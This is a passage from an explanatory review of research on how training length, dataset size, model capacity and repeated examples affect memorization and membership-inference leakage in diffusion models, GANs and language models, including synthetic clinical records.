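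At a 1% false positive rate, LiRA detected 5% of members after the model had processed 5 million images (200 epochs on the 25,000-image training set), more than 95% after 64 million (2,560 epochs) and 99% after 102 million (4,080 epochs). The researchers singled out 64 million because OpenAI had trained a published CIFAR-10 model for the same number of images. However, OpenAI used the whole dataset, so it repeated each image only half as often.

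As training went on, the generated images improved (their FID fell), and LiRA's detection rate rose from 7% to nearly 100%. Stopping early would have reduced the leak in this experiment, but the images would have been worse.

Matsumoto and colleagues used the simpler loss threshold attack on models trained on 12,000 images, and tested a narrower range of 300 to 700 epochs. The attack's AUC rose almost linearly with the number of epochs on both CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The figures of 0.552 and 0.635 in the previous section are the AUCs at 500 epochs. The researchers suggest that a developer could use this linear trend to estimate how many epochs are safe.

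That estimate would hold only for the attack used to draw the line. Pang and colleagues report that attacks that use gradients had close to perfect success at every training length they tried, so any further effect of training would not be visible in their results.

In both studies that tracked attack success during training, steps and epochs rose together, so neither study can show whether the model leaked more because of the extra updates or the extra passes over the data.

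### Good images first, copies later

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) varied training length and dataset size to separate their effects. They trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 CelebA faces, reduced to small greyscale pictures. Their main network had about 4 million weights. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 images, measured the FID and counted the copies. An image counted as a copy if its distance from the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest.

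Training went through two stages. The FID fell quickly, reached its lowest level after about 100,000 steps regardless of the number of training images, n, and then stayed flat. Copies began to appear at about 300 × n steps, so copying started proportionally later with larger datasets.

The table applies these two rules to several dataset sizes. The figures are rough, and the researchers trained models at only some of these sizes.

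| Training images | Good images from | Copies from |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,000 steps | 38,000 steps |
| 330 | 100,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
| 1,024 | 100,000 steps | 310,000 steps |
| 10,000 | 100,000 steps | 3 million steps |
| 32,768 | 100,000 steps | 9.8 million steps |

When trained on fewer than about 330 images, the model starts copying them before it generates good images. With more training images, there is a period when it generates good images without copying. With 10,000 images, this period lasts until about 3 million steps. The model trained on 1,024 images fits this pattern. Bonnaire and colleagues found no copies among its generated images after 190,000 steps, but 47.2% were copies after 1.62 million steps.

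The window before copies appear is not fully safe. A model that produces no copies in 10,000 images could still produce one in every several thousand, and an attacker may generate millions. The test also doesn't directly measure membership inference, which can succeed without any copying. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the losses on training images and new images were almost identical at first, but always diverged some time before copies appeared. Between the divergence and the first copies, the losses already carry information about which images were in the training set, although the generated images look novel.

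In both 2023 studies, attacks detected some members of the training set after a few hundred epochs, while in Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments copying began after roughly 150,000. The networks and images differ too much to compare these numbers directly, but a developer who sees no copies can't assume that membership is hidden.

### Why copying takes so long

It may seem odd that a diffusion model doesn't copy from the start, because copying is the best way to lower its training loss. Estimating the noise in an image amounts to guessing what the image looked like before the noise was added. If the training images were the only images in the world, the best guess would be a weighted average of them, with

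weight of a training image ∝ exp(−(distance between the noisy image and √a × training image)² / 2(1 − a))

Here a is the noise schedule value from the first section. When there is little noise, a is close to 1 and the nearest training image gets almost all the weight, so the guess is nearly a copy of it. A model that minimised its training loss perfectly would therefore generate only training images.

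An invented example shows why this is hard to learn. Suppose each "image" is a single number, real images are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the training set contains only 0.3 and 0.7. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the example ignores the slight scaling by √a. The guess that minimises the training loss is 0.30 for a noisy value of 0.45 and 0.70 for a noisy value of 0.55. Someone who knew the true spread of the data would guess about 0.45 and 0.55.

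The true answer is nearly a straight line, while the copying answer jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 as the noisy value crosses 0.5. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions before jagged ones (spectral bias). The smooth part is roughly the same for any training set drawn from the same source, so learning it produces good new images. The jumps depend on the specific training images, and with more images they become more numerous and closer together, so the network needs longer to fit them.

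Bonnaire and colleagues think spectral bias probably causes the delay in real networks. They could analyse the delay exactly only in a much simpler network, whose first layer is random and fixed and whose second layer learns. They assumed that the data follow a bell curve in many dimensions. The network's error then splits into components that each shrink exponentially at their own rate.

The speeds fall into two groups. The fast components lower the loss on both training data and new data, and their speed doesn't depend on n. The slow ones lower the training loss but raise the loss on new data. They take time proportional to p/λ, where p is the number of units in the first layer and λ is an eigenvalue that depends on the data and the random layer. When p is much larger than n, the smallest λ in the slow group is roughly proportional to p/n, so p cancels and the time is proportional to n,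 as in the experiments.

The same analysis shows that memorization can be prevented as well as delayed. Once n exceeds p, the simple network lacks the capacity to memorize its training set, however long it trains. Bonnaire and colleagues expect real networks to have a similar threshold. In their experiments, the number of images needed to avoid copying kept rising as they extended training to three and then eight times the length needed to produce good images, but they expect that number to level off eventually.

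### Is repetition to blame?

A possible explanation for the 300 × n rule is that the model starts copying an image once it has processed it often enough. The main experiments used batches of 512 images, so after 300 × n steps each image has appeared 300 × 512 times on average, or about 150,000. The n cancels out, so this average is the same for every training set larger than 512 images, which seems to support the explanation.

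Bonnaire and colleagues tested this explanation on sets of 128 to 512 images by putting the whole training set into every batch, so that after any given number of steps, every model had processed each of its images equally often. If a fixed number of repetitions triggered copying, all the models should have started copying at the same step. Instead, the step at which copying began still grew in proportion to the number of images, so a model trained on 512 images took about four times as many steps as one trained on 128. They conclude that a larger dataset changes the problem the network has to solve, and that repetition does not cause the pattern.

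This rules out a fixed number of repetitions as the trigger, at least for small sets, but it doesn't make repetition harmless. Each update averages over the images in its batch, so when the batch contains the whole training set, each image supplies 1/n of every update. With batches of 512, an image appears in 512/n of the batches and supplies 1/512 of each, which is again 1/n on average. In both cases, 300 × n steps give each image a total influence equal to about 300 whole updates. With a fixed dataset, every additional pass still increases that influence.

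### Wider networks get there sooner

Bonnaire and colleagues also compared networks with widths of 16, 32 and 64. The width determines how many features the network computes at each layer. Doubling it roughly halved both the training time needed to produce good images and the time before the first copies appeared. These relationships give the following estimates for 10,000 training images.

| Width | Weights | Good images from | Copies from |
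|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 million | 190,000 steps | 6 million steps |
| 32 | 4 million | 94,000 steps | 3 million steps |
| 64 | 16 million | 47,000 steps | 1.5 million steps |

Since both times shrink by the same factor, the minimum dataset size of about 330 images hardly changes. Widening the model without shortening its training risks copying. By these estimates, a model trained for 2 million steps on 10,000 images would produce no copies at width 32, but at width 64 it would start copying well before training ended.

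The step counts are not a reliable guide to other models. Most developers train diffusion models with Adam, which adapts the size of each update, whereas these experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum. In a smaller test on artificial data, Adam produced the same two stages in far fewer steps. The experiments also covered only three model widths, which is too few to show how the pattern extends to commercial image generators, which are many times larger.

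### More passes through the same text

Developers often train large language models with only one pass through the data. Hayes and colleagues tested how much more a model leaks after further passes. They used models of the GPT-2 design, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, trained on web pages from C4, a public collection.

Their standard training set had 20 tokens per model weight, the ratio that the Chinchilla scaling law gives as the best use of a fixed amount of computation. For a model with 44 million weights, they compared one epoch on the full set with two epochs on half of it.

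| Training of the 44-million-weight model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full set, one epoch | 0.620 |
| Half the set, after the first epoch | 0.628 |
| Half the set, after the second epoch | 0.744 |

The models in the top and bottom rows processed the same total amount of text, so the large difference between them must come from training twice on half as many passages, rather than from more training overall. In the middle row, one pass through half the data gave almost the same AUC as one pass through all of it, so the smaller dataset had little effect by itself. Nearly all of the increase came during the second pass.

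A model with 140 million weights, trained on the full set of about 7 million passages, leaked more with each epoch. LiRA's AUC rose from 0.573 after the first epoch to 0.797 after the tenth. With a training set of only about 524,000 passages, LiRA was more successful and improved faster over the first few epochs.

The starting figure of 0.573 was measured after one pass through the data, but the same design trained for only one epoch gave an AUC of 0.678. Hayes and colleagues think this is because the two set-ups used very different learning rates, which control the size of each update. The gap between the two AUCs is almost as large as the increase from a second pass in the smaller model, so the number of epochs alone is a poor guide to the risk.

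At very low false positive rates, LiRA sometimes detected fewer members after later epochs than after earlier ones, a change that the AUC doesn't show. This happened with both the 44-million-weight and the 140-million-weight models. In these cases, LiRA got better at telling members from non-members overall but could identify fewer members with high confidence. It became more like the broad attack and less like the narrow one, the two invented attacks from the first section. Hayes and colleagues don't offer an explanation. Their result means that training for more epochs increases leakage on average, but not by every measure.

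### Forgetting

Hayes and colleagues studied whether passages seen later in training are easier to identify, using a 140-million-weight model trained for one epoch. The model saw every passage once, so the number of passes could not explain any difference. For each training passage, they calculated how often LiRA correctly identified it as a member and compared this with the step at which the model had trained on it.

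Passages from the end of training were easier to detect. The trend was noisy, as detection rates for passages in the same batch could differ by more than 15 percentage points. Longer passages also tended to be easier to detect, regardless of when they appeared in training. Even so, passages become harder to detect on average when the model goes on to train on other text.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides a more controlled test, with a set of open language models built for research on memorization. Each "standard" model has a "perturbed" twin, trained on the same web text with extra material mixed in, including book passages, biographies, chat conversations and questions from published tests. The researchers chose at random which texts to insert and how many times, from 0 to 256. They removed any documents in the original data that matched the insertions.

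A sentence that appears often on the web may also be simple or conventional, so it is hard to tell whether a model can reproduce it because it was repeated or because it is easy to predict. Hubble avoids this problem by inserting texts at random, so the texts inserted 256 times don't differ systematically from those left out. The insertions make up 0.08% of the smaller training set, which has 100 billion tokens, and they did not noticeably harm the models' general abilities.

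For the timing experiment, Wei and colleagues trained six models with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, inserting the extra texts during only one half or one quarter of training. They then measured the loss on the texts, checked whether the model gave the inserted version a higher probability than alternatives, and prompted it to fill in missing details, such as those in a biography.

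Texts inserted only in the first quarter of training left no sign of memorization in the final model. Earlier checkpoints show that the model had memorized them and then lost them once they stopped appearing. When texts were inserted only in the last quarter, the final model memorized more of them than the regular perturbed model, which had received its insertions throughout training.

The comparison between the first and last quarters is the easiest to interpret, because both models received the insertions over an equally short period. The comparison with the regular model is less clear, because putting all the copies in the last quarter makes them both more recent and closer together, and either change could strengthen memorization. The researchers also say their tests give only a lower limit on what a model has memorized, so an attack with many reference models might still find traces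 of the early texts.

These results explain how a model can train for longer and leak less about a particular person. Memorization of a record from early in training fades if the additional steps use new data, but the model may memorize the record if those steps include it again. Wei and colleagues found separately that a larger training set weakens memorization of the same inserted texts.

### Which texts survive?

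Memorization fades on average, but some passages stay memorized. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) examined how this happens in Pythia, a family of open models with versions saved throughout training. They counted a passage as memorized if the final model, given 32 tokens of it, produced the next 32 word for word. They compared memorized passages that appeared more than five times in the training data with those that appeared five times or fewer. For each group, they used a control group of passages that were about as common but not memorized.

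The model with 1 billion weights began memorizing within the first 1% of training. Its losses on frequently repeated passages diverged from those on the controls by step 256, and its losses on rare passages did so by step 1,000. By step 10,000, its top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in memorized passages, almost double the share for the controls. Its score on a basic grammar test was only then reaching its first plateau.

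This seems different from diffusion models, which produce good images first and copy much later. But the studies measured different things. Bonnaire and colleagues counted copies among everything a model generated, whereas Eichin and colleagues selected passages that the final model had memorized. A language model could memorize a few passages early while most of its training data was still not memorized. Text also contains many exact repeats, so the model sees some passages far more often than others within a single epoch.

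To find out why some passages last, Eichin and colleagues split each change in a passage's loss into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of update × alignment)

Sensitivity is how much the loss on the passage changes when the weights change. Alignment describes the direction of an update to the weights. It is positive if the update lowers the loss on the passage, negative if it raises the loss, and zero if it makes no difference.

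Training on a memorized passage improved the model's performance on that passage more efficiently than training on a control did. For most of training, average alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for frequently repeated passages, about 0.25 for rare memorized ones and about 0.18 for controls.

Around step 256, the updates from the rest of the training data became negatively aligned with the frequently repeated passages, and this alignment grew more negative as training went on. These updates were continually overwriting the repeated passages, which the model retained only because it kept seeing them again. For the rare memorized passages, the alignment stayed close to zero. Other updates mostly didn't affect them, so the model could remember them without repetition.

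This fits the Hubble result. A model should gradually forget texts it learned through repetition once the repetition stops. But this also suggests that further training may not protect rare passages that the model memorizes from only a few appearances, which could include an unusual personal record.

The evidence for that warning is still limited. Each group contained only 32 passages, and the researchers chose rare passages that were still memorized at the end of training, which excluded similar ones that the model had memorized and later forgotten. The alignments also come from simulated updates at the saved points, because calculating them for every real update would have taken far too much computation. A more direct test would be a timing experiment like Hubble's that uses rare passages the model has been shown to memorize.

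### A few epochs of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning comes at the end of training, so there may be no later training to make the model forget the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned image generators in the previous section trained for 500 epochs on 100 images, but recent work on text shows that a model can leak after far fewer epochs.

In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned several models for one epoch on a million 128-token passages. They gave each fine-tuned model the first 50 tokens of a passage and counted the passage as memorized if the model reproduced the next 50 exactly. They excluded passages that the model could reproduce before fine-tuning.

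The results for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights depended heavily on the type of text.

| Fine-tuning data | Share memorized after one epoch |
|---|---|
| General web pages | 0.015% |
| Books | 0.053% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.31% |
| Computer code | 2.56% |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.09% |
| Company emails | 4.59% |

The highest rate was about 300 times the lowest, although the number of epochs was the same. Borkar and colleagues attribute much of the memorization in emails and conversations to duplicates and standard templates. A model can train on the same text more than once in a single epoch, because the same words may appear in many emails.

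The passages also differed in how quickly the model could learn them. Some already had a low loss before fine-tuning. Others started with a high loss that dropped sharply after a single update, and a third group started with a high loss that fell slowly. Using such measurements from the original model, the researchers could predict fairly well which passages it would memorize in a single epoch. The number of passes needed to memorize a passage therefore depends partly on the passage and the starting model.

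*Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (Shailesh K, 2026) tested whether an attacker could tell which texts a model had been trained on after five epochs. The model had 600 million weights and filled in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. Each fine-tuning run used 1,000 texts of one type, such as Wikipedia articles or medical papers. The attacker had the weights, measured the loss with different shares of the text masked, and combined these losses with other internal measurements.

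Across six types of text, the attack had an average AUC of 0.878 and detected 27.4% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Here the attacker learned to recognise members from other texts, knowing which of them were in the same model's training set. When the attacker learned from shadow models instead, the AUC was 0.858 and the detection rate was 19.5%.

With 1,000 texts in batches of eight, five epochs take 625 steps. Hayes and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter model for one epoch, which took roughly 60,000 steps, and LiRA never reached an AUC of 0.7 against it. The models and attacks differ, but the contrast shows that a step count is a poor guide to leakage unless the dataset size is also known. Shailesh K used a fixed number of epochs, as did Borkar and colleagues, so their results show that short fine-tuning can cause leakage, but not how much each additional epoch adds.

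## Does a larger training set protect the people in it?

A larger training set should protect the people in it because each person has less influence on the model. As a simpler case, suppose a company publishes the average salary of a random sample of workers, drawn from a population where salaries average 40,000 with a standard deviation of 10,000. An attacker knows that Ana earns 50,000 and wants to find out whether she was in the sample.

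If the sample has 100 workers, Ana's salary raises the expected average by 100. But the average varies by about 1,000 from one random sample to another, so her effect is only a tenth of the random variation. With 10,000 workers, she raises the average by 1 and the random variation is 100, so her effect is a hundredth of it. In general,

effect ÷ random variation = (person's distance from the mean, in standard deviations) ÷ √n

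where n is the number of people in the sample. A hundred times as much data makes Ana's trace ten times weaker.

The same formula shows why a larger sample protects some people less than others. Ben earns 140,000, ten standard deviations above the mean, so his trace in a sample of 10,000 is as strong as Ana's in a sample of 100.

A generative model also reveals much more than one average. If a hundred unrelated averages each moved by a tenth of their random variation, an attacker could combine them into a signal as large as the random variation itself. A complicated model may therefore need more training data than a simple one to protect the people in it equally well.

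*Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida, 2023) proves a similar rule for training methods whose result depends only on averages over the training data. The advantage of the best possible attack (its true positive rate minus its false positive rate) is at most C/√n, where n is the number of training examples and C depends on the data and the method. Halving this limit takes four times as many examples. Neural networks generally depend on more than such averages, so the rule is only a rough guide for them. The paper also proves that an attack using the loss can be almost perfect against some regression models that fit their training data very closely.

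More data can also help by adding similar examples. The invented address from the first section had an average loss of 2.0 in models that trained on it and 2.3 in models that did not, a gap of three standard deviations. If the training data included many other addresses from the same town, models that had not trained on this one could still predict it fairly well. Their average loss might fall to 2.05, which would leave a gap of half a standard deviation. An address unlike any other in the data would get little of this protection.

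### Early tests on GANs

In 2020, Chen and colleagues trained GANs on datasets of different sizes and attacked them using only generated samples. The table gives the attack's AUC before any correction with a reference GAN. The faces come from CelebA, the patient records are the intensive care data described earlier, and the location histories are Instagram users' check-ins in New York. The researchers used PGGAN for the faces and WGANGP, another GAN design, for the other two datasets.

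| Training examples | Faces | Patient records | Location histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 1,024 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 2,048 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 8,192 | not tested | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 20,000 | 0.51 | not tested | not tested |

On all three kinds of data, an attack that worked well when the training set had about 500 examples was little better than guessing when it had 4,096. Chen and colleagues concluded that releasing a GAN or its samples is likely to compromise membership privacy if the training set has fewer than about 10,000 examples.

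Their own results show that no single training-set size separates safe datasets from unsafe ones. With 8,192 patient records, correcting for how hard each record is to match raised the AUC from 0.52 to 0.56. An attacker with the generator's weights reached 0.59, and one with the discriminator reached 0.98. For location histories, the discriminator still gave an AUC of 0.93 with 10,000 users. The model retained a lot of information about its training records, but very little of it was visible in the samples.

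A training set can also contain fewer people than examples. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of choosing 20,000 celebrity photographs for training. In one, they picked photographs at random, so the same person could appear among both members and non-members. In the other, they picked people and used every photograph of them. Attacks were more successful with the second method. For example, the AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.59 for an attacker with WGANGP's weights. This suggests that extra photographs of the same people protect them less than photographs of new people would, although Chen and colleagues did not test this directly.

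### Diffusion models and the problem of repeated passes

Hu and Pang (2023), in *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models*, ran a similar experiment on diffusion models. They trained separate models on 1,000, 10,000 and 30,000 faces from FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The attacker had access to the model and applied a threshold to the loss at one timestep. At timestep 200 and a false positive rate of 10%, the attack detected all members of the smallest set, just over 65% of the middle set and about 15% of the largest.

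The larger sets also produced better images, with the FID falling from 58 to 34 and then to 24. Privacy and quality improved together here, unlike with early stopping.

A second attack used the model's estimate of how probable each image was. It too was very successful on 1,000 faces and close to guessing on 30,000. With 10,000 faces, Hu and Pang report that it was six times better than guessing at a false positive rate of 0.01%. They tested equal numbers of members and non-members, so this amounts to about six correct detections for one false positive, and counts this small are weak evidence either way.

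In these experiments, the models with more data also trained on each example fewer times. Hu and Pang trained every model for 500,000 steps, then attacked the saved version that made the best images. If those versions came from similar points in training, the model with 1,000 faces had trained on each face about 30 times as often as the model with 30,000. Chen and colleagues also used the same number of steps for every dataset size, at least in their PGGAN experiment.

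The drop in attack success that Hu and Pang found may therefore come from fewer passes over the data as well as from more data, as with Matsumoto and colleagues' results. Bonnaire and colleagues kept the number of passes equal, and their results suggest that size matters by itself, but they measured copying, not membership inference. A developer who collects more images and trains for proportionally longer can't count on the full improvement that Hu and Pang found.

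### Lower risk for each person, more people exposed

A falling detection rate doesn't mean fewer people are exposed, because the rate applies to a larger group. The table below converts Hu and Pang's rates into numbers of faces, assuming equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Training images | Members detected | Non-members wrongly accused | Detections beyond guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 (100%) | 100 | 900 |
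| 10,000 | about 6,500 (65%) | 1,000 | about 5,500 |
| 30,000 | about 4,500 (15%) | 3,000 | about 1,500 |

The last column subtracts the 10% of members that an attacker would flag by guessing at the same false positive rate. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 faces reduced each member's chance of detection by about a third but multiplied the number of detections beyond guessing by six. That number fell at 30,000 faces but stayed higher than at 1,000. Matsumoto and colleagues' results for CelebA also imply a rise and then a fall. At a 1% false positive rate, there would be about 600 detections with 600 images, 3,900 with 6,000 and 350 with 12,000.

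The attack's guesses that a face was in the training set also became less reliable as the set grew. About 91% of the faces it flagged were members with the smallest set, 87% with the middle one and 60% with the largest. An attacker who flags 4,500 members and 3,000 non-members can identify few of the members with confidence.

The total number of detections beyond guessing can also rise under the C/√n rule. If a dataset becomes 100 times as large, the limit on the attacker's advantage falls to a tenth, but the limit on total detections beyond guessing rises tenfold. In Hu and Pang's experiment, the risk fell much faster than 1/√n between 10,000 and 30,000 faces. The advantage at the chosen threshold dropped from about 55 percentage points to 5, rather than to about 32. Fewer passes over the larger dataset may explain part of the difference.

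Someone deciding whether to give a hospital their records will care mainly about their own chance of exposure. The hospital also has to consider how many people might be exposed in total, because anyone it adds to the dataset had no risk from the model before.

### Diluting text in a larger corpus

Wei and colleagues ran a cleaner test of extra data with their Hubble models, because they kept the number of copies of each test text the same. They trained models with 8 billion weights on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and inserted the same test texts into both corpora. The smaller corpus was the first part of the larger one. The inserted texts made up only 0.016% of the larger corpus.

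In nearly all of Wei and colleagues' tests, the model trained on the larger corpus had memorized less when both corpora contained the same number of copies of a text. This held for book passages, personal details and test questions. They therefore recommend diluting sensitive text by training on more data.

The larger corpus also meant five times as much training, with more unrelated text between copies and after the last one. The experiment can't separate the effect of a text making up a smaller share of the data from the effect of the model having more time to forget it. A developer who adds new text and trains on all of it once gets both effects together, so the practical result is the same whichever one is responsible.

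Larger training sets still left some traces of individual texts. In a set of 100 billion tokens, one copy of a test question was enough to raise the models' accuracy on three public benchmarks. In a set of 500 billion, a loss threshold attack on the larger model had an AUC of 0.538 for biographies that appeared once, only slightly better than guessing. A stronger attack might detect more. Even in this larger set, repeating a biography made it much easier to detect.

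### When a smaller dataset leaks less

Hayes and colleagues found that more data does not always reduce the risk. They trained models with 140 million weights for one epoch on sets of 50,000 to 10 million web passages and attacked them with LiRA. The attack worked best on models trained on about 1 million passages, with an AUC of 0.753. The AUC was below 0.7 for both the smallest and the largest sets.

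The likely reason is that one epoch on a small dataset is also a very short training run. This is an interpretation, because Hayes and colleagues did not vary the two separately. They used batches of 128 passages throughout, which gives the following numbers of updates:

| Passages | Updates in one epoch |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | about 390 |
| 1 million | about 7,800 |
| 10 million | about 78,000 |

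After 390 updates, a language model has probably learned little beyond common words and simple patterns. It could learn those from almost any passages, so training on a particular passage makes little difference to the model's loss on it. After 7,800 updates, the model can learn more specific details. After 78,000, it can learn even more, but it has also had much longer to forget most of the passages it saw.

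In the salary example, each person supplied 1/n of the result, so adding people reduced each person's share. But when a model trains for one epoch in batches of 128, each passage supplies 1/128 of a single update, whether the training set has 50,000 passages or 10 million. Extra data can still protect a passage by adding other updates, which may overwrite what the model learned from it.

The multi-epoch run on about 524,000 passages from the previous section supports this explanation. LiRA's AUC was 0.604 after one epoch, 0.864 after two, 0.944 after three and close to 1 after 13. By then the model had processed about 6.8 million passages, counting repeats. One pass through 7 million different passages involved roughly the same amount of text but leaked far less, with an AUC below 0.7.

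A small dataset therefore offers some protection if the developer stops after one pass, but the resulting model probably wouldn't be useful. Developers with little data usually train on it for more than one pass, which removes the protection.

The result is compatible with Hubble's. The peak at 1 million passages corresponds to about 400 million tokens, or three per weight. Wei and colleagues trained their models with 8 billion weights on about 12 or 60 tokens per weight. If the position of the peak depends on this ratio, both amounts were well past it, in the range where more data lowers the risk. This dependence is a guess, because Hayes and colleagues varied the amount of data for only one model size in this experiment.

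### Synthetic patient records

Hospitals often have data on thousands of patients rather than millions, so they need to know whether a dataset of that size is large enough to protect patients' privacy. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) tested this on synthetic intensive care records. Each record tracks nine measurements over time, including heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood sugar, and lists details such as the patient's age, sex and marital status.

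The real data came from two public databases:

| Data | Intensive care stays | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, training | 21,057 | 16,320 |
| MIMIC-IV, validation | 1,282 | 1,000 |
| MIMIC-IV, held out | 22,463 | 17,321 |
| eICU, from other hospitals | 8,348 | 8,163 |

The researchers split MIMIC-IV by patient, so no one's stays could appear in both the training and held-out groups. Some patients had several stays, so there were again more training examples than people.

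The researchers audited four generators: a GAN, a language model, a diffusion model and a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress records and rebuild them. They used several established attacks, including membership inference, and gave the attacker only the generator's published synthetic data. They also tested whether someone with eICU records could use them to attack a generator trained on MIMIC-IV. This threat is realistic because another hospital may have records of similar patients.

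The established attacks were ineffective when the generators had trained on enough data. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that attacks on synthetic records alone were close to guessing at around 8,000 patients, and extends it to newer generators and a more complicated kind of record.

The audit excluded attackers with white-box access, so it doesn't show that a hospital could safely publish the generator as well. The near-perfect attack on Chen and colleagues' patient records needed a discriminator, which three of the four newer generators don't have. But the weights of these generators could reveal more than their samples do.

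The study's title calls such models "privacy preserving", but failed attacks can't establish that. Aubinais and colleagues argue that a different attack might still succeed. The clinical researchers also argue that adding differential privacy would make the synthetic data less useful without the desired gain in privacy. That may be true for the attacks they tried, but differential privacy also limits attacks that nobody has invented yet.

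### People who stand out

Some members can be much easier to identify than others even when the average AUC is close to 0.5. Hayes and colleagues measured how often LiRA correctly identified each of about 16.8 million passages as a member, using 64 target models per passage on average. The overall rate was 54.3%, compared with about 50% for guessing, but many passages had rates above 60%.

In a related test by Hayes and colleagues, the passages that were easiest to detect tended to contain more distinctive, uncommon terms and were more likely to contain a symbol outside the model's vocabulary. Personal records often have similar features, such as rare surnames, but the test used ordinary web pages.

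The risk to any one passage was hard to predict because its chance of detection varied between target models, with an average standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Retraining a model on a similar dataset could therefore expose different people without changing the average risk much.

These measurements come from training sets of a single size, so they don't show whether unusual passages become safer as the data grows. The Hubble experiment comes closer to testing this, because Wei and colleagues compared the same texts in a smaller and a larger corpus. However, they chose at random which texts to insert and reported averages over groups of texts. A direct test would track the most distinctive records through datasets of increasing size.

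People can stand out even in a very large collection of records. The clinical study describes an older case in which a researcher compared 81 news stories about people in hospital with a Washington State database of patient records. The database contained no names, but the researcher identified 35 of the patients from details such as their postcodes, diagnoses and admission dates. The researcher used simple matching on real records, not synthetic ones. A generative model would usually blur such details, but it could still store more about a rare combination of them than about a common one.

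More data can help protect some unusual people by adding others like them. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, a dataset of 10,000 patients will contain about one case, and anything a model learns about the disease must come from that patient. A dataset of a million will contain about 100 cases, so each has much less influence on what the model learns. But the larger dataset will also contain about one patient with a disease that affects one person in a million, and anything the model learns about that disease must again come from a single patient.

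## How do model size and repeated examples change the picture?

Privacy risk depends on how much the model can store and how often each example recurs, as well as on the amount of data and the length of training. Fifty thousand passages are a lot for a model with 100,000 weights but very few for one with a billion. Even if the developer makes a single pass over the corpus, a passage that appears 64 times gets 64 times as much training as one that appears once.

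### How much a model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much language models store by training them on random tokens. Random tokens follow no pattern, so a model that predicts them must have stored them. Ordinary text does follow patterns, so a model can predict it well without having trained on it.

The researchers drew every token from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each one carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information and a 64-token string carries 704. After training, they calculated how many bits someone who had the model would still need to write the string down exactly:

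bits stored = 704 − sum over all tokens of log₂(1 / probability of the correct token)

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, each token still takes 1 bit to encode, for a total of 64 bits. The model has therefore stored the other 640 bits.

They did this for models of the GPT-2 design with 100,000 to 20 million weights, using larger and larger sets of strings. The total amount stored rose with the size of the set until it reached a ceiling, which they call the model's capacity. For a model with 6.9 million weights, the ceiling was about 25 million bits, enough to store about 36,000 complete strings.

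Capacity was roughly proportional to the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Individual models trained with 16-bit numbers ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. Switching to 32-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits did not add capacity. As a check, Morris and colleagues fixed the number of strings at 4,096 and varied their length. They predicted that the model would store all the information in the data, up to its capacity. The predictions were off by 1.7% on average.

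The figure is less certain for other designs and training methods, and an earlier study with a different method put it at about 2 bits. The figure is also a lower bound, because training may not find the weights that store the most. Reaching a model's storage limit also takes a lot of training. After about 250 passes over 8 million strings, one model had stored only a little over half as much as it did from smaller sets.

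For real text, the researchers counted only the information a model stored about a passage beyond what a reference model trained on much more data could predict. Once the training set exceeded their capacity, the models stored less about each passage and got better at predicting new text. One theory is that when a model can't store every passage separately, it has to rely on what the passages have in common.

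### What the average does and doesn't predict

The model with 140 million weights that Hayes and colleagues attacked would have a capacity of about 504 million bits. That is 72 bits per passage if it trains on 7 million passages, and about 10,000 bits per passage if it trains on 50,000.

The passages averaged about 400 tokens. If each token carries 4 bits that the model couldn't work out from general patterns, each passage carries 1,600 bits. The model could then store the smaller set six times over, but less than 5% of the larger one. For the larger set, it would have room for about 72 bits per passage, which would lower a passage's average loss by only about 0.12 nats per token.

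A model can have enough capacity to store a passage without storing it. One epoch on 50,000 passages was probably too short for the model to learn much about any of them. Capacity matters more once the model has trained long enough to use it. In the multi-epoch runs described earlier, the model with about 960 bits of capacity per passage leaked more after two epochs than the model with 72 bits per passage leaked after ten.

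Morris and colleagues used this relationship to write a formula that predicts the success of a loss threshold attack. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, and guessing scores 0.5 in their tests. The predicted score falls from 1 to 0.5 along an S-shaped curve as the dataset grows relative to the model's capacity. They fitted the formula on small models and tested it on two larger ones they trained. The table converts their dataset sizes into capacity per 64-token passage, counting 3.6 bits of capacity per weight.

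| Capacity per passage | Predicted F1 | Observed, 124 million weights | Observed, 1.56 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 300 bits | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| about 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| about 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The formula works well at the ends and less well in the middle, where the score changes fastest. The two models differ twelvefold in size but gave similar results in each row, which supports the view that the ratio of capacity to data matters more than either alone. Many current language models train on at least 100 tokens per weight, which leaves about 2 bits of capacity for each passage of this length. Morris and colleagues conclude that a loss threshold can't reliably identify the average training passage in such a model.

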